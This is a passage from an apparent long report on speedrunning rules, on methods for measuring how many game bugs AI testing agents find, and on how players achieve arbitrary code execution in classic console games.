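Other games also rely on incomplete lists. Jolielegal's guide for *God of War 3*, *Techniques and skips allowed/banned on Glitchless*, is explicitly non-exhaustive. In *Unrestricted vs. glitchless*, a moderator for *Stray* bans four tricks before the full rules exist, including one that gains speed from the collision shapes of stairs. The *Glitch-Restricted rules* for *Gothic* allow leniency when an accidental glitch "obviously didn't help", so somebody has to judge from the video whether it did.

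### Controllers, cartridges and emulators

Even any% limits how players may interact with the game. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Leaderboard Rules* allow almost all glitches but ban physical manipulation of the console, such as tilting the *Ocarina of Time* cartridge in its slot until the game malfunctions. They also ban controllers with added functions, but let players remove the springs from the shoulder buttons. Players may generally do whatever they can with an ordinary controller, though people disagree about what counts as ordinary.

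A normal directional pad can't register left and right at the same time, but a program or a modified controller can send both. In *Super Mario Bros.*, pressing both allows tricks that save 14 frames, about a quarter of a second, in a tool-assisted run. The rules for human players forbid it. In *Moving runs on Switch to separate category*, players of another game discuss how the Switch allows similar inputs without any tampering. The moderators moved the affected runs to a separate category, including one player's world record. He accepted the decision after reading the discussion.

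Customs also differ on turbo controllers, which press a button rapidly while the player holds it down. Speedrun.com forbids them by default, but each game's rules can allow them. *Speedrunning or Playing the Playing the Game* (2018), a personal blog post, claims that Western audiences usually reject turbo, while Japanese runners are respected for their skill with it in menus.

Many *Ocarina of Time* any% runners play on the Wii because its official emulation of the game makes a crucial SRM glitch possible. In August 2024, a glitch hunter called MrCheeze showed that the same glitch works on the Wii U and might save two seconds there. *Ocarina of Time Speedrun Gets a Route Refresh* (Scott, 2024) describes the method, in which a rubber band holds one controller's stick in an exact position while the player uses a second controller. The method was not allowed on the leaderboard because the rules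 permit only one controller, not because of the rubber band. Some players objected that Nintendo had designed the Wii U to work with several controllers.

Unofficial emulators can also give players an advantage without their knowledge. The moderators of *Super Mario 64* had assumed that nobody would turn off the emulator's speed limit, because the game would run absurdly fast. They later learned that with the limit off and certain audio plug-ins, the game ran at normal speed but loaded faster. They explicitly banned turning off the limit and removed the affected runs they found, but stressed that players might have changed the setting by accident. Since April 2022, moderators of a side leaderboard for *Ocarina of Time* have rejected emulator runs within 10 per cent of the record, so that emulator inaccuracies don't decide close contests.

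The *Super Mario Bros.* community accepts both emulators and keyboards, according to Guinness World Records' *American gamer beats Super Mario Bros in just 4 min 54 sec*, but it has had a bitter dispute about controls. In October 2025, moderators voted 8 to 1 to let players switch between a keyboard and a controller during a run. Four months later, they voted 14 to 2 to ban it, according to gram.pl's *Afera w speedrunningu. Super Mario Bros. i zarzuty spisku*.

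The ban affected the runner Niftski, who was trying to match a theoretically perfect run. Kotaku (2026) reports that Niftski accused the record holder, averge11, of conspiring with moderators to rig the second vote. In reply, averge11 said he had no excuse for some of the behaviour Niftski had documented. The moderators lifted the ban in July 2026. The game stayed the same throughout, but any automatic check based on these rules would have needed rewriting three times in ten months.

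### Do the rules amount to a specification?

Scholars of speedrunning disagree about what the rules describe. Scully-Blaker's *A Practiced Practice* separates a game's implicit rules, such as the assumption that Link can't pass through doors, from the explicit rules in its code. Players can break the implicit rules but not the explicit ones, because if Link passes through a door, the code allows it.

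Hemmingsen treats the code as the physics of the game and compares a new glitch to the Fosbury Flop, the backwards high jump that was unexpected but broke no rule. If he is right, the rules of any% limit what the player may do but not how the game may behave. He lists four forbidden kinds of action: modifying the hardware, modifying the code, faking the recording and using cheat codes.

The ban on cheat codes is the hardest to explain on this view, because the programmers put the codes in the game and the player enters them with a normal controller. Skill can't be the whole reason for the ban, since players may use glitches that make Link practically invincible. Hemmingsen argues that speedrunners value subverting the designers' intentions above everything else, and that a cheat code subverts nothing. If so, the any% rules are almost the opposite of a test oracle, because they allow shortcuts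 the designers never intended and ban the ones they built.

Glitchless looks more like a specification. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (2024) describes it as completing a game largely as the developers intended. Hemmingsen disagrees, saying it really means "selectively excluding certain glitches", usually to keep a route that players enjoy. The split that created GSR supports him, since players there argued about which route to preserve. He also mentions *Morrowind*, a role-playing game with nearly 450 quests, where the record without major glitches was 4 minutes 56 seconds. That category doesn't ban every glitch, but the time shows how far a run can stray from the intended game even without the major ones.

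Ricksand agrees that current rules are temporary agreements and considers this a defect, because the same run could set a record one month and be disqualified the next. He would replace them with the general principle that a glitchless run may use a mechanic if and only if doing so doesn't contradict what is true in the game's fictional world. A bomb blast can throw Link across a gap in his world, so the damage boost is legal. Ricksand admits that the principle doesn't help with abstract games, and that it is unclear whether Link could really lengthen a jump by swinging his sword in mid-air. A more basic limit for a studio is that the principle would also accept the route around EA's elevator, since a fictional world may contain nothing that stops a hero from climbing a slope.

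Designers write invariants to cover faults that nobody has found yet, while most speedrun rules name a technique after somebody has used it. The No SRM category shows the weakness of naming techniques, because its ban did not cover a different glitch with a similar effect. GSR's rule that items must come from natural sources is closer to an invariant. It rules out any other way of getting an item, including ways not yet discovered, although people have to agree on what a natural source is.

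Speedrunners can write most of their rules after glitches are found. A surprising glitch causes some arguments and perhaps leads to a new category, but anyone who wants to use it can still do so in any%. If someone learns to duplicate valuable items in an online game, the studio can't split its customers into categories, so it has more reason to write invariants before exploits are found.

Studios could still use the ban lists as a source of tests. Each entry describes, often with a video, a trick that people have performed, and a developer could check whether a new game on the same engine allows it. The lists are less useful for teaching a model what designers intended. A model trained on the glitchless rules would learn that killing Link to avoid a walk is legitimate play, because the players who voted on those rules allowed it.

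## Measuring how many bugs an agent finds

Nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real game. A studio's bug tracker includes only bugs that somebody has found, and a speedrunning community's list of banned tricks has the same limit. Testers therefore can't directly measure what share of all the bugs an agent finds. They instead measure recall, the share of known bugs it finds, and the result depends heavily on where the list of known bugs came from.

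### Planted bugs, old bugs and new ones

A developer who plants bugs in a game, as Ariyurek and colleagues did with 45 in their puzzle games, can calculate exactly what fraction of them an agent finds. That fraction leaves out any bugs nobody thought to plant. People tend to plant faults they can describe in a sentence, such as a missing collision shape. A glitch like the backward long jump in *Super Mario 64* comes from several rules acting together, and a developer would already have to understand how they interact to plant a similar one.

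A program can plant bugs faster than a person can. *GameXpert-Bench* (2026) uses one to plant 19 to 27 bugs at a time in finished web games, and coding agents then have to diagnose and repair them. With so many bugs in one game, some may hide others. For example, if a door no longer opens, a tester who can only play the game can't reach the bugs in the room behind it.

In a rediscovery test, the agent gets an old version of a game whose bugs people have since found. EA's agents rediscovered six known exploits in an outdated build of *NHL 26*. The bugs in such a test occurred naturally, and they mattered enough for someone to record them. However, the test scores the agent only against bugs people have found, so it gets no credit for finding new ones.

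Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, ran a large rediscovery test on ordinary software. They took copies of 20 software projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and listed 2,457 bugs in them that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best agent found 20.8 per cent of the listed bugs, and only 6.7 per cent of its findings matched anything on the list. But when a panel of language models checked samples of findings from nine agents, it judged 84 per cent of the unmatched ones to be real bugs. The researchers estimate from the rate of fixes that maintainers would repair 7,200 to 9,400 of the bugs in those copies within ten years, so the list holds only a quarter to a third of them.

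Scoring agents against an incomplete list of known bugs can rank them in the wrong order. *Active-SWE* (2026), another test on ordinary software, had human experts compare the valid bugs that agents found with the bugs on record. GPT-5.5 averaged 3.0 valid bugs (9.6 per cent on record) and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 1.2 (48 per cent on record). Counting only recorded bugs would put Opus ahead, by about 0.6 to about 0.3, although GPT-5.5 found two and a half times as many valid bugs.

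A field test counts new bugs in a current game that the developers confirm, such as the three that Wuji found. This is the most convincing kind of evidence, because it would be hard to tune an agent to bugs that nobody knew about. But the total number of bugs in the game is unknown, so the count doesn't show what share of them the agent found. Finding three bugs would be an excellent result if the game had four, but a poor one if it had 3,000. A studio can divide the confirmed bugs by the number of reports to get the agent's precision, but that leaves out every bug the agent didn't report.

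Confirming bugs takes developers' time, so Maniar and Banatt had a language model confirm the unplanned bugs in BugGym. Even after a bug is confirmed, developers may not want to fix it. Paina and colleagues estimate that at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs their agents reported would still be unfixed in ten years.

### GBQA

*GBQA*, published in April 2026, tests language models on 30 games with 124 verified bugs. AI agents acting as a producer, designers, programmers and artists built the games, which run in a web browser. A testing agent then looked for bugs in each game. If it found too few, the system added more features or story branches and tested the game again. Three professional testers checked the agent's 378 reports and accepted 124.

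The paper describes the bugs as injected, but its answer key comes from the testing agent's reports, so any bug that agent never noticed is missing from the denominator. Because the testing agent was also a language model, the answer key probably favours bugs that language models can find.

One of the games, *Castle*, is a text adventure in a haunted manor with eight rooms. The player has to find three fragments of a key and combine them to open the front door. The game has three listed bugs: two fragments are enough to make the key, the bedroom description mentions a small key before the player opens the drawer that hides it, and items the player drops don't appear in the room description.

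The testers graded each bug by how hard it is to discover. An easy bug is visible in a single observation, a medium one takes a short chain of actions and some reasoning about the rules, and a hard one can be found only by a tester who remembers what happened much earlier. The grades are slightly inconsistent, since the bug with the bedroom drawer is rated easy in the list of bugs but medium in the instructions for graders.

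An agent plays by sending commands to the game and reading the replies, so the scores don't cover graphics or exact timing. After each action, the agent compares the result with what it expected. If something looks wrong, it tries to reproduce the problem before reporting it. It keeps notes within a session and between sessions. When the researchers took this memory away, the agent kept retesting the same things, and the share of bugs it found levelled off early.

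Each model played with budgets of 50, 100, 200 and 500 steps. In one mode it had only the game, like a player, and in the other it also had the design documents and source code. The best model was Claude Opus 4.6 in the mode where it reasons at length before answering:

| Steps | Bugs found with the game alone | Bugs found with documents and code |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 21 (16.94%) | 31 (25.00%) |
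| 100 | 29 (23.39%) | 43 (34.68%) |
| 200 | 36 (29.03%) | 51 (41.13%) |
| 500 | 44 (35.48%) | 60 (48.39%) |

Access to the documents and code helped the model about as much as a fivefold increase in steps. It found 43 bugs in 100 steps with them and 44 in 500 steps without them. Without extended reasoning, the same model's best result fell from 60 bugs to 47. Every other model scored lower, from 41.13 per cent for the largest Qwen3.5 model down to 8.87 per cent for a small Llama model.

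The gains shrink as the budget grows, but they don't stop. In a separate analysis, Opus 4.6 with the documents had found most of the easy bugs it would ever find by step 300, while its share of the hard bugs was still rising near step 500. A single recall figure therefore depends on the budget as much as on the agent, and a short test is especially unfair to an agent that is good at hard bugs.

Newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra have superseded all the tested models. They seem to have no published GBQA scores, so 48.39 per cent is a result from early 2026, not a limit on what language models can do.

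*GBQA* reports recall but not precision, on the grounds that a missed bug is worse for a studio than a false report that somebody can filter out. This is reasonable up to a point, but it rewards agents for reporting a lot. Across the agents that Paina and colleagues tested, recall and the number of findings had a correlation of 0.94. The testers who checked the 378 GBQA reports also had to filter out most of them, rejecting 254.

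### What more runs can find

A studio can raise recall by running an agent several times. If a single run finds a certain bug with probability p, K independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^K, and so

P(at least one run finds it) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

The formula also gives the number of runs needed to find a bug. A studio needs 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of finding a bug that turns up in one run out of ten, and 299 runs if the bug turns up in one run out of 100.

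The formula can overestimate how many faults a group of explorers will trigger. In the results of Yang and colleagues, one small explorer triggered 65.7 per cent of the 213 faults on average. With p = 0.657 and K = 6, the formula predicts that six explorers would trigger 1 − 0.343⁶, or 99.8 per cent, and miss at most one fault. They actually triggered 88.3 per cent and missed about 25.

The explorers chose their actions independently, so the problem is using one average for faults that differ in difficulty. Nearly every run triggers the easy faults and misses the hardest ones. As an extreme example, suppose that 11.7 per cent of the faults are impossible for any explorer to trigger, and that each run has a 74.4 per cent chance of triggering each of the others. The average is still 65.7 per cent, but six runs together now trigger 88.3 per cent of the faults, and 600 runs would trigger no more.

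The real pattern is presumably less clear-cut, but the missed faults look like the harder ones. In 119 of the tasks, the tester had to do something specific to expose the fault, such as walk into an object or look away and back. All six explorers failed in about 18 of these, or 15 per cent. In the other 94 tasks, where the fault was visible to anyone who got near it, all six failed in about seven.

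Once several runs have found the easy bugs, a different tester is likely to find more new ones than another run of the same tester. A better tester can also outperform several weaker ones. In the worlds made with Unreal Engine, one trained explorer brought 67.5 per cent of the faults into view, compared with 59.5 per cent for six untrained explorers combined. Switching to another language model may not add enough variety, however. Paina and colleagues found that all their agents reported similar types of bug, in proportions quite different from those among the maintainers' fixes.

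### Estimating what nobody found

Two testers can estimate the total number of bugs without a list of them all by using capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and let them go. If half the fish in a second catch carry marks, they conclude that they marked about half the fish in the lake.

Suppose one tester finds 12 bugs and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The first tester found 6 of the second tester's 10 bugs, which suggests a recall of 60 per cent. If 12 bugs are 60 per cent of the total, there are 20 in all:

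N ≈ 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Between them, the testers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different bugs, so about four remain. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. One more bug in common would lower the estimated total from 20 to about 17, and one fewer would raise it to 24. Somebody also has to decide when two reports describe the same bug, and a single mistake in matching them changes the estimate just as much.

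The larger problem is that the method assumes every bug is equally easy to find, or at least that bugs hard for one tester aren't also hard for the other. Suppose the game contains another 20 bugs that neither tester has any real chance of finding. The testers still find 12 and 10 bugs, with 6 in common, so the estimate stays at 20 when the true number is 40.

The same thing happens when the hard bugs are merely difficult. Imagine 10 easy bugs that each tester finds 90 per cent of the time and 30 hard ones that each finds 10 per cent of the time. On average, each tester finds 12 bugs, and they share 8.4, nearly all of them easy. The estimate comes to about 17 instead of 40. More generally,

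estimate ≈ N × ab / (ab + c)

where a and b are the two testers' average chances of finding a bug, and c is the covariance between their chances, which is positive when the same bugs are hard for both. In the example, ab is 0.09 and c is 0.12. Two copies of one agent have a positive c almost by definition, so a studio that compares them should read the result as a minimum.

If the testers are good at different things, c is negative and the estimate is too high. For example, one could treat the maintainers in the *PROBE* study as the first tester and its best agent as the second. The agent made 8,285 findings and matched about 511 of the maintainers' 2,457 bugs. If 85 per cent of its findings were valid and none were repeats, the formula would give about 34,000 bugs. But the maintainers mostly fixed different types of bug from those the agents reported. They fixed incomplete handling of inputs,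 for instance, more than twice as often as the agents reported it. The overlap is therefore small for reasons unrelated to the total number of bugs. A studio can at least get a low estimate from two similar testers and a high one from two dissimilar testers.

A single tester's record contains some of the same information. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) credits Böhme with observing that software testing, like ecology, is about discovering species. If a tester keeps finding new bugs, many others are probably still hidden. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next test finds a new bug is about f₁/n, where n is the number of tests so far and f₁ is the number of bugs found exactly once.

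*STADS* (2018), which develops the idea for programs that test software with random inputs, also estimates the total number of bugs with a formula called Chao1. The formula adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of bugs found, where f₁ is the number found exactly once and f₂ is the number found exactly twice. Suppose 1,000 runs find 30 different bugs, eight of them once and four of them twice. The next run then has about a 0.8 per cent chance (8/1,000) of finding a new bug, and the estimated total is 30 + 64/8 = 38.

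Most methods in *STADS* assume that the chance of hitting each species stays about the same throughout testing. Copies of a finished policy meet that condition, but an agent that is still learning doesn't. A curiosity reward drives the agent away from places it has already visited, and GBQA's agent uses its memory to avoid repeating tests, so a bug may turn up only once because the agent didn't go back. Even when the assumption holds, the estimate covers only bugs that this tester could find. If a bot that never leaves its navigation mesh found nothing new for a month, the estimate would suggest that the game was nearly free of bugs.

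### Comparing the studies

The following studies used different games, bugs and budgets, so their recall figures don't rank the agents:

| Study | Known bugs | Where the bugs came from | Budget | Best recall | False reports |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|---|
| *GBQA* | 124 | A testing agent found them and people confirmed them | 500 steps per game | 48.4% | Not given |
| BugGym, by Maniar and Banatt | 48 | The researchers planted them | 30 to 45 minutes per trial | 64.6% | 0 to 10.7% of reports |
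| WorldAuditBench, by Jiang and colleagues | 213 | The researchers planted them | 40 actions per explorer | 55.9%, by Yang and colleagues | Not part of the score |
| *NHL 26*, by Fuchs and colleagues | At least 6 | Playtesters had found them in an old build | 14 hours for ten agents | Unknown | Not given |
| *PROBE*, by Paina and colleagues (ordinary software) | 2,457 | Maintainers later fixed them | One pass over all the code, for $1,185 | 20.8% | About 15% of sampled findings |

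Easy bugs can inflate any of these figures. An agent that finds 90 per cent of easy bugs and 10 per cent of hard ones scores 74 per cent on a test with 40 easy bugs and 10 hard ones, but 26 per cent if those numbers are reversed. Researchers should therefore report recall separately for each difficulty level.

Hints have a similar effect. When Jiang and colleagues hid two or three faults in a world and told Gemini 3.8 Flash the type of only one, it found that fault in 43 to 48 per cent of runs. Their figures imply that it found the others only 17 to 20 per cent of the time.

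A model may also have seen descriptions of the bugs in training. *GameXpert-Bench* uses unpublished games partly because a pilot with 50 open-source games showed signs that models had seen them in training. The risk is especially high in rediscovery tests, because patch notes, walkthroughs and videos often describe old bugs. Paina and colleagues cut off their agents' internet access and deleted the projects' later history, but neither step removes what a model learned in training. They found that the agents were no better at bugs fixed early in the 18 months than at those fixed late, which is mild evidence against a leak. Future GBQA scores will need the same scrutiny, because the paper prints all three bugs in *Castle*.

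Most of these studies use a language model as judge, and its reliability depends on what it has to decide. In *GBQA*, the judge only has to decide whether a report matches a bug on the list, and its ratings had a 0.90 correlation with human ratings. GPT-5.2 was both the judge and one of the models tested, but its low score of 22.58 per cent gives no sign of bias in its own favour.

In *PROBE*, a person checked 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with the panel on 93 per cent of those that both could decide. Agreement was worse on whether the bugs in the answer key were real. In a sample of 100, the person rejected 12 and a model rejected 17, but only 6 were rejected by both. *Active-SWE* reports average scores of 69 and 70 from two model judges and 68 from human experts. The similar averages are reassuring, but judges can give the same average while disagreeing about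 individual reports. The best safeguard is for a person to check a random sample of verdicts, including cases where the judge decided that the agent had found nothing.

Finally, a recall figure is hard to interpret without a human score. People solved 83.4 per cent of the WorldAuditBench tasks, so the agents' 55.9 per cent is well below human performance. *GBQA* reports no human score, so its 48.39 per cent might be close to what a professional tester would find in the same games, or only half as much. For a fair comparison, people also need a budget comparable to the agents'. The WorldAuditBench students had only ten minutes per task, and experienced game testers with an afternoon might have found nearly everything.

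## Running arbitrary code through controller inputs

The bugs that researchers plant to test agents tend to be simple, such as a wall without a collision shape. Arbitrary code execution is far more complex. A player moves objects, throws away items or turns on the spot until the game runs a program that the player has put into its memory. The speedrunner dannyb told Digital Trends, in *Ocarina of Time Speedrunners Break Game New Ways*, that the player always needs fine control over some part of memory, to make the data there look like code, and a way to send the processor to that part.

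### Data and instructions in one memory

A console's memory works like a long row of numbered boxes. Each box holds a byte, a number from 0 to 255, and the box's number is its address. Programmers usually write bytes and addresses in base 16, where address 16,920 becomes $4218.

Everything in the game is a number in one of these boxes, including Mario's position and the program's instructions. The Super Nintendo (SNES) processor reads 76 as an instruction to jump to the address in the next two boxes, but in a list of objects on the screen, 76 may mean 76 pixels from the left edge. Both are stored the same way, so the processor will run a position as an instruction if it ever reaches that box. Most modern systems can mark memory as data and prevent it from being run, but the SNES can't.

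Many jumps go through a pointer, a number in memory that is the address of something else. For example, a game can keep a table that holds, for each kind of object, a pointer to the code that moves it. If a glitch creates an object that isn't in the table, the game may use an unrelated number as the pointer and send the processor to the wrong place. The numbers there usually make no sense as code, and the game crashes. To prevent that, players arrange those numbers beforehand.

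### Five Yoshis and a P-Switch

*Submission #3957* (Masterjun, 2013) explains each step of a tool-assisted run that brings up the credits of *Super Mario World* in 1 minute 40 seconds. The run relies on the table the console uses to determine what to draw. Each entry has four bytes: an object's horizontal position, its vertical position, the number of its picture, and its properties. Players can hardly influence the last two, but they can change the positions by moving the object.

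1. Mario uses a glitch with the tongue of Yoshi, the dinosaur he rides, to stun a flying question-mark block. An object with the ID 250 appears, which the game never normally uses.
2. The game looks up the code for this object incorrectly, and the processor jumps to $0322, inside the drawing table.
3. The processor runs the numbers there as instructions. An extra-life mushroom that Mario has prepared supplies numbers that make it skip ahead, almost to the entry for a P-Switch, a button that Mario can carry around.
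4. The P-Switch is at horizontal position 76 and vertical position 25, and its picture has the number 66. As an instruction, 76, 25, 66 means "jump to $4219".
5. The addresses from $4218 to $421F hold the buttons that players are pressing, so the processor now runs button presses as a program.

Masterjun chose the P-Switch because its picture has the right number. Its entry would land in the right part of the table only if the P-Switch was in slot 2, near the bottom, but the game puts each new object in the highest free slot. Mario therefore creates five Yoshis, which keep their slots when they leave the screen. He also needs a mushroom, which appears once Yoshi has eaten ten red berries. With several Yoshis around, the mushroom appears beside the one in the highest slot, far behind Mario, so he has to sacrifice four of them. A player trying to finish the level would do none of this. The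 run took 45,875 re-records.

The program that starts the credits is 11 bytes long, but the controllers supply only 8 bytes at a time. Masterjun spread a version of it over four frames, adding instructions that wait for new input and then jump back to the start. This can fail on a real console because the processor can read the button data while it is still changing. The emulator Snes9x didn't reproduce that problem. An earlier run with the same glitch, by a player called antaasas, worked only because of an emulator bug.

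### Pong, Snake and a longer program

Once button presses run as code, a player can use a short program to load a longer one. Masterjun did this for Awesome Games Done Quick, a charity speedrunning marathon, in January 2014. The first 100 seconds or so are the same as in the credits run. Then the controller inputs load a new program, which turns *Super Mario World* into *Pong* and *Snake*. The audience saw this live on a real SNES with an unmodified cartridge, according to Hackaday's *Teaching Mario to Play Pong and Snake Through Innumerable Exploits* (2014).

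A replay device entered the data because no person could have done it fast enough. The device emulated eight controllers, each supplying two bytes per read. According to *Submission #4156* (Masterjun, 2014), the console read them three times per frame, which gives 48 bytes per frame, or nearly 2,900 a second. The device's owner later mounted a replay device on a toy robot, and the pair became known as TASBot.

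### Programs made of Pokémon items

Pokémon players had run arbitrary code this way earlier. Hackaday's *Programming a Game Boy While Playing Pokemon* (2012) describes a 1-minute-36-second run of *Pokémon Yellow* by p4wn3r. The game stores its item list just before the data that determines where doors lead, so p4wn3r could corrupt the list to change where his character's front door led. This altered the game's data but ran no new code. The run inspired Robert McIntyre, known as Bortreb, to make the game execute a program he had entered with the buttons. McIntyre's *Pokemon Yellow Total Control Hack* contrasts this with chess, where no sequence of moves can change the rules.

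Hackaday covered that run in November 2012, five months before Masterjun submitted the credits run. Cecil, Liusvaara and Potter give the opposite order in *Pokémon Plays Twitch*, perhaps because they were thinking of the earlier *Super Mario World* run that worked only in an emulator.

In April 2013, a forum thread listed in Glitch City Laboratories' *Arbitrary Code Execution Discussion* introduced a method for running arbitrary code in *Pokémon Red* and *Blue*. Using a glitch item called 8F makes the processor run the contents of memory as code, starting at $D163, where the game stores the number of Pokémon in the player's party. From there, a jump can lead to the item list. Each item has an ID number and a quantity, so a player can write a program by carrying the right items in the right quantities and order.

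Cecil and colleagues used a related trick at AGDQ 2015. They reset the console while it was saving, which left the game with a party of 255 Pokémon. The menu for reordering the party could then rearrange memory far beyond the end of the real list. Throwing away 24 of an item lowered a byte by 24. After many swaps and discards, they had a working program of about 14 bytes.

That program read the buttons and stored the input as data at 30 bytes a second. The Super Game Boy, the adapter that plays Game Boy cartridges on an SNES, cancels left and right if both are pressed, so a single reading couldn't produce every byte. The program instead took readings on two frames and subtracted one from the other to get each byte. It then loaded a 39-byte program that took control of the SNES itself, and further programs raised the speed to 3,840 bytes a second. The last one displayed live messages from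 viewers on the streaming site Twitch.

The team chose *Pokémon Red* partly because fans had already disassembled it, turning the numbers on the cartridge back into a readable list of instructions. Even so, the team found by trial and error that their emulator's timing was eight frames off from the real console's. Each test took about five minutes.

### Doing it by hand

In January 2015, SethBling became the first person to reach the *Super Mario World* credits this way by hand on a real console, with a time of 5 minutes 59.6 seconds. The method came from another player, Jeffw356, who had used it on an emulator the previous July, according to Dot Esports.

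Hackaday's *Reprogramming Super Mario World from Inside* (2015) explains how SethBling's run differs from the tool-assisted run of 2013. Mario collects a coin at the same moment as Yoshi eats it, so the game records that Yoshi has something in his mouth but not what it is. An enemy called Chargin' Chuck then appears in the empty slot, and Yoshi swallows it. Chuck is marked as a power-up, but the developers never wrote code for that power-up because Yoshi isn't supposed to be able to eat Chuck. The processor ends up running the horizontal positions of objects as instructions. SethBling had already placed those objects so that their positions encoded a jump to the credits, so he didn't have to change buttons on every frame.

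He still needed exact positions. His video description, copied on HN Theater, links to an album of pixel-perfect locations, a modified version of the game to help with the trick, and a script that displays information in an emulator. He later programmed a version of *Flappy Bird* into the game by hand, which took almost an hour of precise input in which any mistake would have ruined the attempt, Digital Trends reports. By early 2018, he had cut the credits run to less than 55 seconds, with certain buttons held down on four controllers, as Key describes in *Speedrunner 'Beats' Super Mario World Within A Minute* (2018).

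### The rock that Link no longer holds

The method in *Ocarina of Time*, called stale reference manipulation (SRM), depends on a pointer that the game fails to clear. When Link lifts a rock, the game stores a pointer to the rock's data and keeps writing the rock's position and angle there. If the rock is far enough off camera when Link enters a new area, the game removes it from memory but keeps the pointer. Something else can then load into the same place, and the game overwrites parts of it with numbers that depend on where Link is and which way he faces. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *SRM Overview* distinguishes three uses: changing an object's data, such as the contents of a treasure chest; redirecting a pointer to other code already in the game; and changing or creating code.

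Notes on TASVideos for a tool-assisted run of 6 minutes 37 seconds show how much preparation the third use can take. Link collects particular rupees and crosses the border between two areas several times, sometimes while charging a sword attack and sometimes with a certain character out of view. Each crossing changes what the game loads and where. Finally, he drops the rock while facing within a range of about a quarter of a degree, or 44 of the 65,536 steps in a full turn.

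The drop changes one instruction so that the processor jumps into Link's data, where two angles are stored side by side, the direction he last moved in and the direction he last targeted. Together, the angles must form one exact number, which the processor runs as an instruction to jump to the latest button presses. Six frames of input on two controllers then start the credits.

The discovery went quickly once players understood what they were seeing. In October 2019, a player called Glitches0and0stuff noticed that an object carried by Link's boomerang had turned into a door when he changed rooms. Two weeks later, the same player could edit the contents of chests, and two weeks after that, players were running their own code. Glitch City Laboratories' *The Legend of Zelda* dates the published method to 10 November. Reid's 2026 talk *Ocarina of Time* puts the discovery of SRM in January 2020,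 which must be too late. Players had seen similar oddities with walking bombs in 2007. According to the TASVideos notes, the difference by 2019 was much better tools for inspecting the game's memory.

People were soon using SRM in real time. Nintendo Life's *Speedrunner Beats Zelda Ocarina of Time in Under 10 Minutes* (2020) reports that Lozoots finished the game in 9 minutes 56 seconds that February. According to GamesRadar+'s *Zelda*, later routes take less than four minutes and use the letters in save file names as part of the setup.

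TASBot's most elaborate demonstration, at Summer Games Done Quick 2022, also used SRM. The speedrunner Savestate did the setup by hand on an unmodified cartridge. TASBot then streamed in new scenes, music and a story in which Link obtains the Triforce, a relic that players had sought for years. In *Triforce% OoT ACE Showcase*, dwangoAC credits 21 years of reverse engineering by the game's community and two and a half years of work by more than 25 people. Most of them tested their parts on a modified game that ran their code without the setup, because only Savestate could do the setup by hand.

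### What a program would need to find one

These discoveries all required the same four things. An agent rewarded for score or progress lacks most of them, while a search tool that can read memory and reload savestates has some.

| Requirement | Example | Score-driven agent | Search tool with memory access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing where the game keeps its data | The drawing table at $0322 | Lacks it | Reads every byte, but people have to explain what the bytes mean |
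| Knowing how the code works | Object 250 leads to a wrong address | Lacks it | Lacks it unless people supply a disassembly |
| Many steps without visible progress | Five Yoshis, four of them sacrificed | Has no reason to take them | Can look for them if people set intermediate targets |
| Exact positions | A P-Switch at 76, 25 | Can press the right buttons, but a near miss earns nothing | Can retry until the numbers match |

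Exact positions are the easiest part for a search tool to find. Masterjun could have used a vertical position of either 24 or 25. If the P-Switch were equally likely to land anywhere on a grid of 256 by 256 pixels, one placement in 32,768 would be right. At 2,000 frames a second, the speed of Murphy's NES emulator, a program could try that many one-second placements in about 16 minutes. But someone has to set 76 as the target, and to choose that number they need to know that the processor will run it.

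The *Ocarina of Time* run shows the same division of labour. Its makers worked out what the rock had to overwrite, then used simulation tools to look for a setup that would achieve this and let them skip two slow rupees, but found none.

A search tool could also check the address of every instruction the processor runs and report when the processor starts executing data, such as object positions or button presses, as code. This would catch the *Super Mario World* glitches without rules specific to Yoshi or Chuck. The check needs exceptions for games that load code into memory themselves, as *Ocarina of Time* does for its characters.

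A jump to a wrong address is a bug even if nobody has arranged the memory there, so a studio needs less than a speedrunner does. Bulbapedia's *Arbitrary code execution* warns that using a glitch item such as 8F without preparation runs unpredictable code and can destroy the save file. An agent that looks for crashes could therefore find the jump without working out how to arrange the memory. One commenter under Hackaday's 2015 article proposed much the same approach, with random inputs fed to a cluster of emulators and people reviewing any glitches that result. Random play would seldom produce object 250, though, because Yoshi's tongue has to hold one object and catch another just as an enemy hits Mario, and Mario needs a power-up to attempt it.

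SRM looks like a better target for an automatic check. People stumbled on its symptoms at least 12 years before anyone could explain them, so an exploring agent might well stumble on them too. A developer with the source code could add a rule that no pointer may refer to an object the game has removed, which is a standard check for memory errors in modern software. The test would then fail the first time an agent carried a rock out of view and into another area, long before anyone worked out how to use the bug to reach the credits.

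## Glitches found decades after release

*Ocarina of Time* players took more than a decade to understand SRM, and some glitches in other heavily played games went undiscovered for even longer. The eight discoveries below came 14 to 40 years after each game's release.

| Game | Found | Finder | Effect | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Wind Waker* (2002), HD remaster | August 2016 | Girtana1 and LinkOscuro | Link gets past a barrier | A new trick for gaining speed, plus luck |
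| *The Wind Waker*, GameCube original | July 2019 | Several players | The barrier never loads | A new trick, after years of searching |
| *Super Mario 64* (1996), Wii version | 2018 | Not reported | Platforms slowly lift Mario, so he needn't jump | Not reported |
| *Tetris* for the NES (1989) | 2021, then December 2023 | A program, then Willis Gibson | The game crashes | Very long play |
| *The Lost Levels* (1986) | March 2025 | Luigi's Sidekick, then speedrunners | Players run their own code | Accident, then analysis |
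| *Super Mario Bros.* (1985), disk version | By April 2026 | threecreepio and teammates | Players run their own code | Carried over from *The Lost Levels*, with disassembled code and a small search |
| *GTA: San Andreas*, PC version (2005) | By February 2026 | Not reported | The story jumps to its end | Similar tricks already existed in re-releases |
| *Ocarina of Time* (1998) | 2026 | Not reported; ZFG publicised it | Bosses take damage from the wrong weapons | Not reported |

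### The barrier in The Wind Waker

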